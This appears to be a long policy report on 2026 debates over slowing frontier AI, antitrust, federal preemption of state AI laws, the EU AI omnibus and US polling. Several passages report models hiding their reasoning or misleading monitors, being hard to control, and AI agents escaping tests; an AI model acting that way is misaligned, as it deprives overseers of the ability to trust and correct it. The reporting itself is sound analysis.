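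These delays were short, and nobody has shown that a company would accept a long one while its competitors carried on. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Felstead's explanation is that the companies were racing each other and none could be confident that the others would pause too. Alternatively, the companies may have seen no need to pause, as Amodei says he thought at the time.

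The table also leaves out everyone except the two companies. Most of the people a catastrophe would hurt work for neither, so a speed that suits both companies could still be too fast for the public.

### The calls for a slowdown

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* notes that they wanted governments to have the option of slowing down and did not ask for an immediate pause. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that more time would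 help but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

On 4 September, the legislators who wrote the three state laws on frontier models also called for a pact between the companies. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework at once and let third parties verify it. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, though they did not want the framework to replace legislation. Their request counts against citing the state laws as proof that gradual rule-making is enough.

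Amodei published his own plan on 12 September, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training and its safety promises.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
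3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wants to slow progress without halting it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives an example of the second step. If a model could break into software at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass agreed safety checks before developing it further. Companies could also limit the computing power they use in training, or how far they let AI improve AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the companies needed to pace frontier development, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

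Evaluators make cheating easier to detect, but the September plan included no penalty for it. Amodei's November essay went further, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent *full recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds its own successors without people, and to control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but thinks it is still too weak. A company could write a risk assessment that satisfies the law without revealing much, and he asks who would decide whether it was good enough.

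Independent researchers have suggested more specific controls. The AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, wants governments to regulate when developers may build AI above a set level of ability. Its earlier plan began with an international agreement, but in *How to pace the US frontier* it suggests the United States could regulate its own companies first. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

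Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, asked for less on 30 November, when he called on the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" under which people would always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four principles as human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. None requires anyone to slow AI development. The G20 leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act.

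### Doubts inside the companies

On 24 November, the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In tests, some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. The sources said the models had been difficult, and at times impossible, to control. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would eventually trick them.

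Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that the employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

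Two dozen people are a small share of the staff at two large companies, and readers can't check what anonymous sources saw. Still, these sources know the models better than any outsider does, and staff who own shares have a financial reason to keep quiet. Anthropic's answer also supports part of their case, because no outsider has to approve what a company does with a dangerous model that it keeps for its own engineers.

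### Would China stop?

AP reported in September that President Trump portrays AI as a race with China in which there is no second place. On this view, an American slowdown would hand the lead to a rival that had not agreed to slow down. The two countries would then be under the same pressure to race as the companies are, and no regulator has authority over both countries.

Amodei shares some of this worry, and it is one reason he rejects a full pause. He would protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, guarding models against theft, and stopping rivals from training models on American models' answers. The AI Futures Project adds that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

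These replies work only if the slowdown is shorter than the lead. The Knight First Amendment Institute's paper against nonproliferation argued that rivals can match a leading model within months. If so, the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up the lead unless China also slowed. Export controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. *China Daily* described the plan as a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

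A country gains nothing by being first to build a system that nobody can control. If the US and Chinese governments both believed that racing was likely to end that way, racing would no longer serve them better than slowing down, and they could cooperate without trusting each other much. They agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax, and said of cooperation with China, "Why would I want to do anything?"

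### Uncertain forecasts

Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor object to burdensome restrictions based on speculative dangers, and Anthropic has acknowledged that the trends behind its own warnings might level off.

One reply is to make the restriction depend on evidence. Felstead describes a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test each frontier model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers pause similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If no model ever fails, the scheme requires little more than the testing. The July statement is less demanding still, since it calls for governments to build the tools for a slowdown before anyone knows whether they will need them. These replies support preparation and conditional pauses convincingly, but are much less convincing for an immediate slowdown,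 which has drawbacks even if the danger never appears. They also depend on tests detecting the danger, and a model that deceives its monitors might pass.

Uncertainty is as much a problem for people who think the risk is small. Amodei told CBS News that the chance of something bad happening was very low if companies built AI in the right way. Mowshowitz found no explanation in the November essay of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build it that way.

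### Competition law and incumbents

A pact between AI companies to slow down might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, forbids those that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead thinks a joint pause could fall into this group. Safety might not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that price competition would endanger the public.

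The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. A company that pauses alone breaks no rule because it has made no agreement. Companies that each hired the same auditor to run tests and trigger pauses would have a better defence than companies that promised each other to stop. But the notices, checks and penalties that make a pact effective are also evidence that it exists, so a private pact strong enough to change companies' incentives is the kind most likely to lose in court.

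The first test came quickly, on 18 September, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow development, which they said would make their subscriptions less valuable (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They want an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint rests almost entirely on the executives' public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

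Several current and former antitrust officials think companies can already cooperate on safety without the waiver Amodei wants, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. They point to a 2014 federal statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. But that statement doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development, as the race argument would require.

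Others suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted barriers to protect them from challengers (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. If every company had to slow down equally, the leaders would keep their lead.

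A statute would resolve most of the legal objection. If Congress required every developer to stop at a specified danger threshold, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. The statute could also include a penalty for not stopping, which a private pact lacks, and a public body would set the threshold. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. A statute would not remove the worry about incumbents, because the same companies would lobby over where to set the threshold. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and national governments. Such an assembly might choose a pace that the public could accept, but it could not penalise a company that ignored it unless governments gave it the power to do so.

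## The case that governance restrains AI too much

Other critics think governments already hold AI back, and would see a compulsory slowdown as the worst form of the same mistake. They argue that AI rules delay useful products, keep small firms out and split one large market into many. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this case to a House subcommittee in September 2025. His testimony, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (Thierer, 2025), contrasts a European habit of regulating first with an American habit of letting companies sell a new product and answer for any harm afterwards. Both major US parties chose the American approach for the internet in the 1990s, and he thinks it explains why the United States leads in nearly every part of computing.

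Thierer would have the Commerce Department's testing centre oversee the safety of frontier models, with more money and authority from Congress if necessary, and he accepts that new federal rules on transparency or liability may make sense. He objects mainly to regulation by the states. President Trump takes a harder line. AP reported that he promised in September 2026 to "never stifle the growth" of AI. Some Democrats share part of the worry. Congressman Sam Liccardo warns in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, an opinion piece on his office's website, that slowing down would let China write the rules for the next century.

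### The unseen victims of delay

Officials take the blame when they approve a product that kills people, because reporters find the victims and their families sue. They rarely take the blame for holding back a product that would have saved people, because nobody can say who those people were. This gives officials a reason to wait too long. Suppose an AI tool for reading medical scans would save 1,000 lives a year. If a review delays it by six months, 500 people die whom the tool would have saved, so the review is worthwhile only if it prevents at least as many deaths.

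Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, extends the argument to products that nobody has thought of yet. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?* (2026), she compares predicting AI's future now with predicting the internet's in 1996. She cites the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, as an obstacle because concerns about complying with it kept various AI products out of Europe early on.

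The argument is strongest against a general pause. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause AI development indefinitely, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* cites a projected $10.3 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. It adds that the pause would shrink the AI company returns that Sanders had wanted to use to pay for public programmes. But the investment figure measures what companies expect to spend, and what they spend it on could turn out to be dangerous or useless.

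The people a good rule saves are also invisible, since nobody can name the patients a rejected device would have injured. Officials may well lean towards delay, but that doesn't mean any particular delay is too long. The argument also hardly applies to the three state laws on frontier models, because none of them imposes a waiting period.

In the United States, the clearest government delays of 2026 came from the Trump administration. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how June's export controls made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, while the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency, but opponents of regulation also dislike this kind of intervention. James Pethokoukis of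 the American Enterprise Institute cites Thierer's complaint that an informal security review can delay a model with little public explanation. In a passage that Instapundit reposted as *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, he calls this risky for a rich company and "impossible" for a start-up that releases open models. Both camps have a point, because companies can't plan for informal White House demands the way they can for published rules.

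### Small firms and fixed costs

Fixed costs such as audit fees burden small firms most, which is why some critics think safety rules protect incumbents. Differing state laws add to the burden because a company may have to pay these costs again in each state. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) makes this point about privacy, where more than 20 states have their own comprehensive laws. Those laws also limit the data companies can use to train models, which may make tools such as fraud detectors less accurate.

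Suppose, for illustration, that following one state's AI rules costs a company $100,000 a year. A large company that makes $5 million a year in Vermont gives up 2% of that and stays. A start-up that makes $60,000 there would lose $40,000 by staying, so it leaves. Vermonters then have fewer products to choose from, and the large company has one fewer competitor. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, predicted such withdrawals at a debate in December.

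The frontier laws mostly avoid this problem. Their revenue threshold exempts smaller developers from most duties, and a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer. The argument is stronger against laws on how businesses use AI, which can apply to a ten-person company that sells a hiring tool.

Yet federal officials have also fought laws that spare small firms. Utah's HB 286 had the same training threshold as the three state laws and applied its strictest duties only to companies with revenue of $500 million or more. Its author, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican, and a House committee passed it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in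 the Senate. A wish to protect start-ups can't explain much of that opposition, though the White House might still have worried about 50 states passing such laws, or about any state regulating model development.

### When state laws conflict

States introduced more than 1,100 AI bills in 2025 and enacted well over 100, but most of them don't contradict each other. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) gives the example of a hiring tool. California required its seller to test for bias and keep records for four years, Colorado required an impact assessment, and New York City required an independent audit and its own form of notice. Each place also defined its main terms differently. The commentary calls these requirements contradictory, but a company could meet all of them if it could afford to. Schruers gave a better example of conflict.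 Some online-safety laws make a service verify its users' ages, while others restrict collecting or keeping the personal information it would need to do so.

When one state's law is stricter than the others, a national company will often follow it everywhere. Thierer thinks this undermines the idea of states as laboratories, because a state that wants lighter rules can't try them out if every company already follows California's. This is a serious objection to the gradualist case, because we can't learn which rules work best if companies follow the same ones everywhere. Thierer adds that AI systems improve as more people use them, so rules that divide the market make the product worse as well as more expensive.

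The reply is that the frontier laws overlap heavily. For example, a company that meets New York's deadlines for incident reports also meets those of California and Illinois. CSIS found that American and European frameworks came to resemble each other because the same companies, researchers and campaigners helped shape them, and because state legislators coordinated their bills. A pending Michigan bill could reduce this overlap. It would cover a model that cost $5 million in computing power if its developer had spent $100 million on models over the previous year, and it would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. If it passed, a company could have safety duties in Michigan for a model that California's law doesn't cover.

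Thierer's testimony quotes three Democratic governors who complained about the patchwork of state AI laws: Jared Polis of Colorado, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York. All three have since signed AI laws, which suggests that the patchwork worries them less than they say. Lamont signed a broad one in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

### Rules written too early

Thierer lists terms that state bills define differently, including "high risk", "consequential decision" and even "artificial intelligence". A definition that fits today's products may fit next year's badly, and legislators rarely reopen a law once companies have adapted to it.

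New York nearly made the mistake of tying a rule to one training technique. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, a draft of the RAISE Act singled out *distilled* models, which developers train on a larger model's answers. CSIS points out that another technique could produce small, powerful models that such a rule would not cover. Legislators removed the reference before the final version.

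In 2024, Colorado passed a law against *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unfair treatment of protected groups by automated systems. In 2025, the legislature postponed its start to 30 June 2026 because of its costs and confusing provisions. Governor Polis signed a milder replacement on 14 May 2026. Only weeks earlier, in *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), lawyers at Proskauer had told employers to prepare for the original.

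An employer that followed the lawyers' advice paid to prepare for duties that never took effect, although defenders of state lawmaking can say that both legislatures corrected themselves in time. DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* quotes Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University, who thinks uncertainty about the rules harms innovation more than complicated rules do. If he is right, an attempt to cancel the rules can do some of the same harm, because nobody knows whether it will succeed.

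### The drive to override state laws

Congress can preempt state laws, as it has for aviation and railways. In 2025, Republicans tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, and an attempt to add it to a defence bill also failed.

Trump then issued an executive order, which the Federal Register printed as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that 50 sets of rules burden start-ups, that some states push models to give false answers, and that some state laws regulate conduct beyond their borders. The order set several agencies to work:

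- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, starting within 90 days of the Commerce list.
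- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceiving consumers overrides a state law.
- White House advisers had to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state ones, but not those on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI.

A president can't repeal a state law by order, so these steps depended on courts, agencies and Congress. The first test was in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. The department argued in a press release that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, because it made companies prevent unintended differences between groups while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department's complaint did not mention effects on interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in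 Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). So even a ruling for the government might not have addressed the patchwork of state laws, which was the first reason given in Trump's order. The firm added that Commerce had missed its March deadline, which also held up the FCC's step.

Colorado replaced its AI law before any court ruled on it. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but the legislature had already been unhappy with the law for a year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

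On 1 July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override Colorado's original act wherever the two conflicted. The FTC reasons that a company deceives its customers if it secretly alters a model's accurate answers to satisfy a state. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, finds almost no argument for preemption in the text but a fairly aggressive theory of the FTC's own power to police AI models, which is odd because the statement resulted from an order against excessive regulation. The statement would not be binding even in final form, and EPIC says the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

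Congress offered a more reliable route. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft Great American AI Act that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose it, including Fiefia, who later called three years "a lifetime in AI".

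The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations, and it would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still apply their general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. The bill would also limit informal restrictions like those of June. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), federal officials could restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency power set out in the bill. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify its order, and could then go to court.

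Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November, Trahan announced that the bill would instead use *floor preemption*, which overrides weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones in place. If Congress set a seven-day deadline for incident reports, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California's 15-day deadline would be overridden. It would be harder to judge a state law with a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law was more protective. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

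A federal floor would give companies much less than they wanted, since any state could still set stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a run of defeats for the industry. The industry's headline claim, that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, rests on CCIA's own assumptions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, with wider incident reporting and new audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

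Trump could veto such a bill. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees this as an opening for modest rules that both sides could accept. But deadlock is just as plausible and would leave the state laws in force.

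### Europe's AI omnibus

The EU has reconsidered part of its own AI Act. The Act sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to sort job applicants or decide who gets credit. Most of these requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. In September 2025, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote the EU's 2024 report on competitiveness, called for a pause in this part of the Act until its drawbacks were clearer. Two months later the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late.

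Help Net Security reports that the resulting amendments, the AI Omnibus, moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay supports the complaint about early rules, since legislators had set a start date before anyone knew whether the standards would be ready. But the EU only postponed the duties. Companies that had prepared for 2026 gained little from their effort, and job applicants rejected by faulty systems must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

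The omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Huddleston argues that governments should respond narrowly to problems with specific uses of AI, and this ban comes closer to that principle than the high-risk duties do.

European officials don't accept that rules and growth are opposed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the Act gives innovators "legal certainty" and called its enforcement a step towards AI that people and businesses can trust. The economic argument for this is sound. A hospital that can't tell a safe diagnostic tool from a dangerous one may buy neither, or buy the cheaper one, so the maker of the safe tool gains little from its care. A rule that keeps dangerous tools off the market lets the hospital buy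 with confidence, so careful companies sell more. This works only if buyers believe that someone enforces the rule and that it requires the right checks, and repeated delays to its start date give them no assurance of either.

### Common ground with the defenders

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Thierer thinks governments should mostly regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone, and that general laws already cover much of the harm. He quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that the state's consumer-protection, anti-discrimination and data-security laws apply to AI as they do to anything else.

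Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Thierer about the role of the states and about checks in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor favour several regulators over one, and they want audits and transparency rules whichever forecast about AI proves right. Thierer wants Congress to bar states from regulating frontier models. He could accept a federal transparency law, so his objection to California's SB 53 is largely about who should write the rules.

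On discrimination, Thierer would stop states from requiring bias audits and impact assessments, and let them act only under general law, after someone has been harmed. That works when the victim knows what happened. But a woman whose job application a model rejected may never learn that a model was involved, let alone that it marked her down because of her sex, and without knowing that, she can't sue.

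## Whether policy follows the public or the industry

If AI companies steer policy, laws are likely to differ from public opinion mainly where the companies disagreed with the public. Researchers can check for this pattern by comparing polls, the laws passed, and what the companies asked for. Some of the American evidence fits it, and some contradicts it.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In May, Fox News (2026) asked registered voters which of two aims should come first in AI regulation, and four in five chose protecting the public. By the autumn, AI agents had escaped several companies' tests, and three more polls had found large majorities in favour of public protection. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers compulsory safety standards. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that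 asked people to choose between safety and leading the world in AI. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) asked voters in Georgia who should regulate AI.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 15–18 May; 1,002 registered voters; ±3 points | Should regulation prioritise protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation, or promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public? | 80% protecting the public, 19% innovation |
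| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September; 1,202 adults; ±3.5 points | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 adults, online; ±3 points | Is it more important that the US develops AI safely and responsibly, or that it stays ahead of the rest of the world? | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
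| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 7–15 October; 1,000 likely Georgia voters, by telephone; ±3.1 points | Should the government do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves? | Nearly 70% want the government to do more |

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025 and stood at 61% among Republicans. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

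Support is just as high for some specific rules. In July, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about several. It found that 89% wanted companies to publish their safety test results, 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one.

No federal statute does any of these things. Two days after Quinnipiac finished its interviews, President Trump announced the Accord, in which companies volunteered for outside assessments. In the poll, 86% of respondents said such assessments should be required. So federal policy in 2026 was much closer to what the companies had agreed to than to what most people told pollsters they wanted. The three states with frontier laws had adopted some of what the public wanted.

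### What the questions leave out

These majorities are less informative than they look. Few people will choose innovation when the option warns that it "increases risks to the public", as Fox's did. Fox also left "public interests" undefined, so a voter who thinks the public mainly needs new medicines quickly could have chosen the same answer as one who fears a catastrophe. The 80% result shows that people want regulation to protect them, but gives little indication of what they want protection from.

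Advocacy groups sometimes ask more leading questions. ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) asked Republican voters whether the federal government should be able to delay an AI system's release if national security experts had determined that it posed a serious cyber or biological threat, and 81 per cent said yes. The question assumes that experts have already established the danger, which is usually what a company and a regulator would be arguing about.

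The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives some idea of how much wording affects poll results. The institute, which is also an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters in June and described federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%. Wording had a similar effect on attitudes to data centres. 57% wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was to allow it under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included compulsory safeguards. A 19-point swing could create or destroy a narrow majority, though it probably couldn't reverse the majorities in the table.

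Most of the questions also mention a downside that respondents won't notice, such as slower innovation. A question that mentioned a cancer drug arriving two years late might get a different answer. The downside politicians mention most is losing ground to China, and the polls are more useful on that issue. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation while 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, and notes that these answers don't show how people rank safety against staying ahead of China. The Reuters/Ipsos poll made people choose between safety and staying ahead, and they chose safety by a 50-point margin. AP-NORC asked people to rate each goal separately. About eight in ten called human control of AI extremely or very important, and slightly fewer than half said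 the same of competing with China.

Another doubt is whether people have thought about AI policy. To address this, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave people background information and arguments for and against each policy before they answered its questionnaire. For *Common Ground 2026* (2026), the program surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. Across these places, 75% to 83% favoured a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce regulations, and 71% to 85% wanted new AI programs that make critical decisions, such as those that sort job applicants, to pass a government-designed test first.

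Those proposals go well beyond the three state laws, so informed people don't seem to want less regulation than others do. But the researchers recruited participants from online panels that people choose to join. They also picked policies on which earlier surveys had found agreement between the parties, so their results can't show how much the parties agree on AI policy in general.

### Whom people trust to regulate

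In Fox's May poll, 54% of voters said the technology industry should have "a great deal" of responsibility for regulating AI, while 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of state governments. This result fits badly with the rest, and someone could read it as support for self-regulation.

A three-point gap is too small to mean much in a poll of this size, though. Fox also asked about each body separately, so the same voter could assign a great deal of responsibility to all of them. And people may have meant that companies have a duty to behave well, which is different from trusting them to write their own rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

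In December 2025, a Fox poll asked voters to name the one body they trusted most on AI regulation. The industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%), while 11% wanted no regulation. The industry led only because the poll divided government into three options, which together received 61%.

People want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it can do it properly. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. When Navigator let people pick up to three regulators they trusted, 48% chose independent experts from outside government and the industry, 33% chose a new federal agency, and 21% chose AI companies. Gallup found almost equal support for rules written by the government (54%) and for shared rules written jointly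 by companies (53%), but 72% wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems.

So the polls show clearer public support for outside scrutiny than for any particular body to carry it out. A law that relies on private auditors, as Illinois's does, might satisfy as many people as one that creates a federal agency, provided the auditors really are independent.

### How much voters care

A politician can safely ignore a large majority if few of its members vote on the issue. When Navigator asked people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, 21% included AI. That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61% chose inflation. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, commissioned that poll for his new organisation,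 so he had no reason to want AI to rank last.

WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents were more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter AI guardrails. But the question covered only AI, so a voter could answer yes and still choose a candidate because of another issue, such as the price of groceries.

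Stigler's theory of capture expected industries to do well where they care a great deal and voters can't reward or punish each decision separately. Voters cared very little for most of the time that the states were writing their AI laws. By comparison, people notice data centres. Opposition to a new one nearby rose from 65% in March to 72% in September, according to Claims Journal, and WSHU reports that leaders in New York and Connecticut have spoken out against data centres or approved moratoriums on them. Governments acted faster on a nuisance that people could see and hear than on safety testing, which people knew little about.

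The public also worries about different risks from those that frontier laws address. In a July survey of 1,000 registered voters, *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) found that people worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. AP-NORC found about as much support for protecting workers as for keeping AI under human control. The state laws on catastrophic risk do nothing for a truck driver who expects to lose his job to a self-driving truck. Even if a legislature passed every safety rule the companies oppose, it could still leave much of this public demand unmet.

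### Election money

In 2026, AI companies and their investors spent heavily on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include technology executives and investors, is a network of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The Texas Tribune reports that it supports candidates who want one national framework for AI instead of separate state rules. NOTUS calls "national framework" an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. Leading the Future's main opponent, Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards and received $20 million from Anthropic. Because an AI company paid for much of the safety campaign, these contests are not simply the industry against the public.

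The available counts differ on which side spent more. Fortune (2026) reported in late June that AI groups had spent more than $50 million on the year's elections, including $22 million from groups that favour lighter rules and nearly $28 million from groups that favour safety rules. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker with data to 22 June, puts the total at $47.1 million but has the groups that favour lighter rules ahead, with $26.3 million from Leading the Future and $1.9 million from Meta, against $18.9 million from Public First and Anthropic. The counts probably differ because they classify the groups differently.

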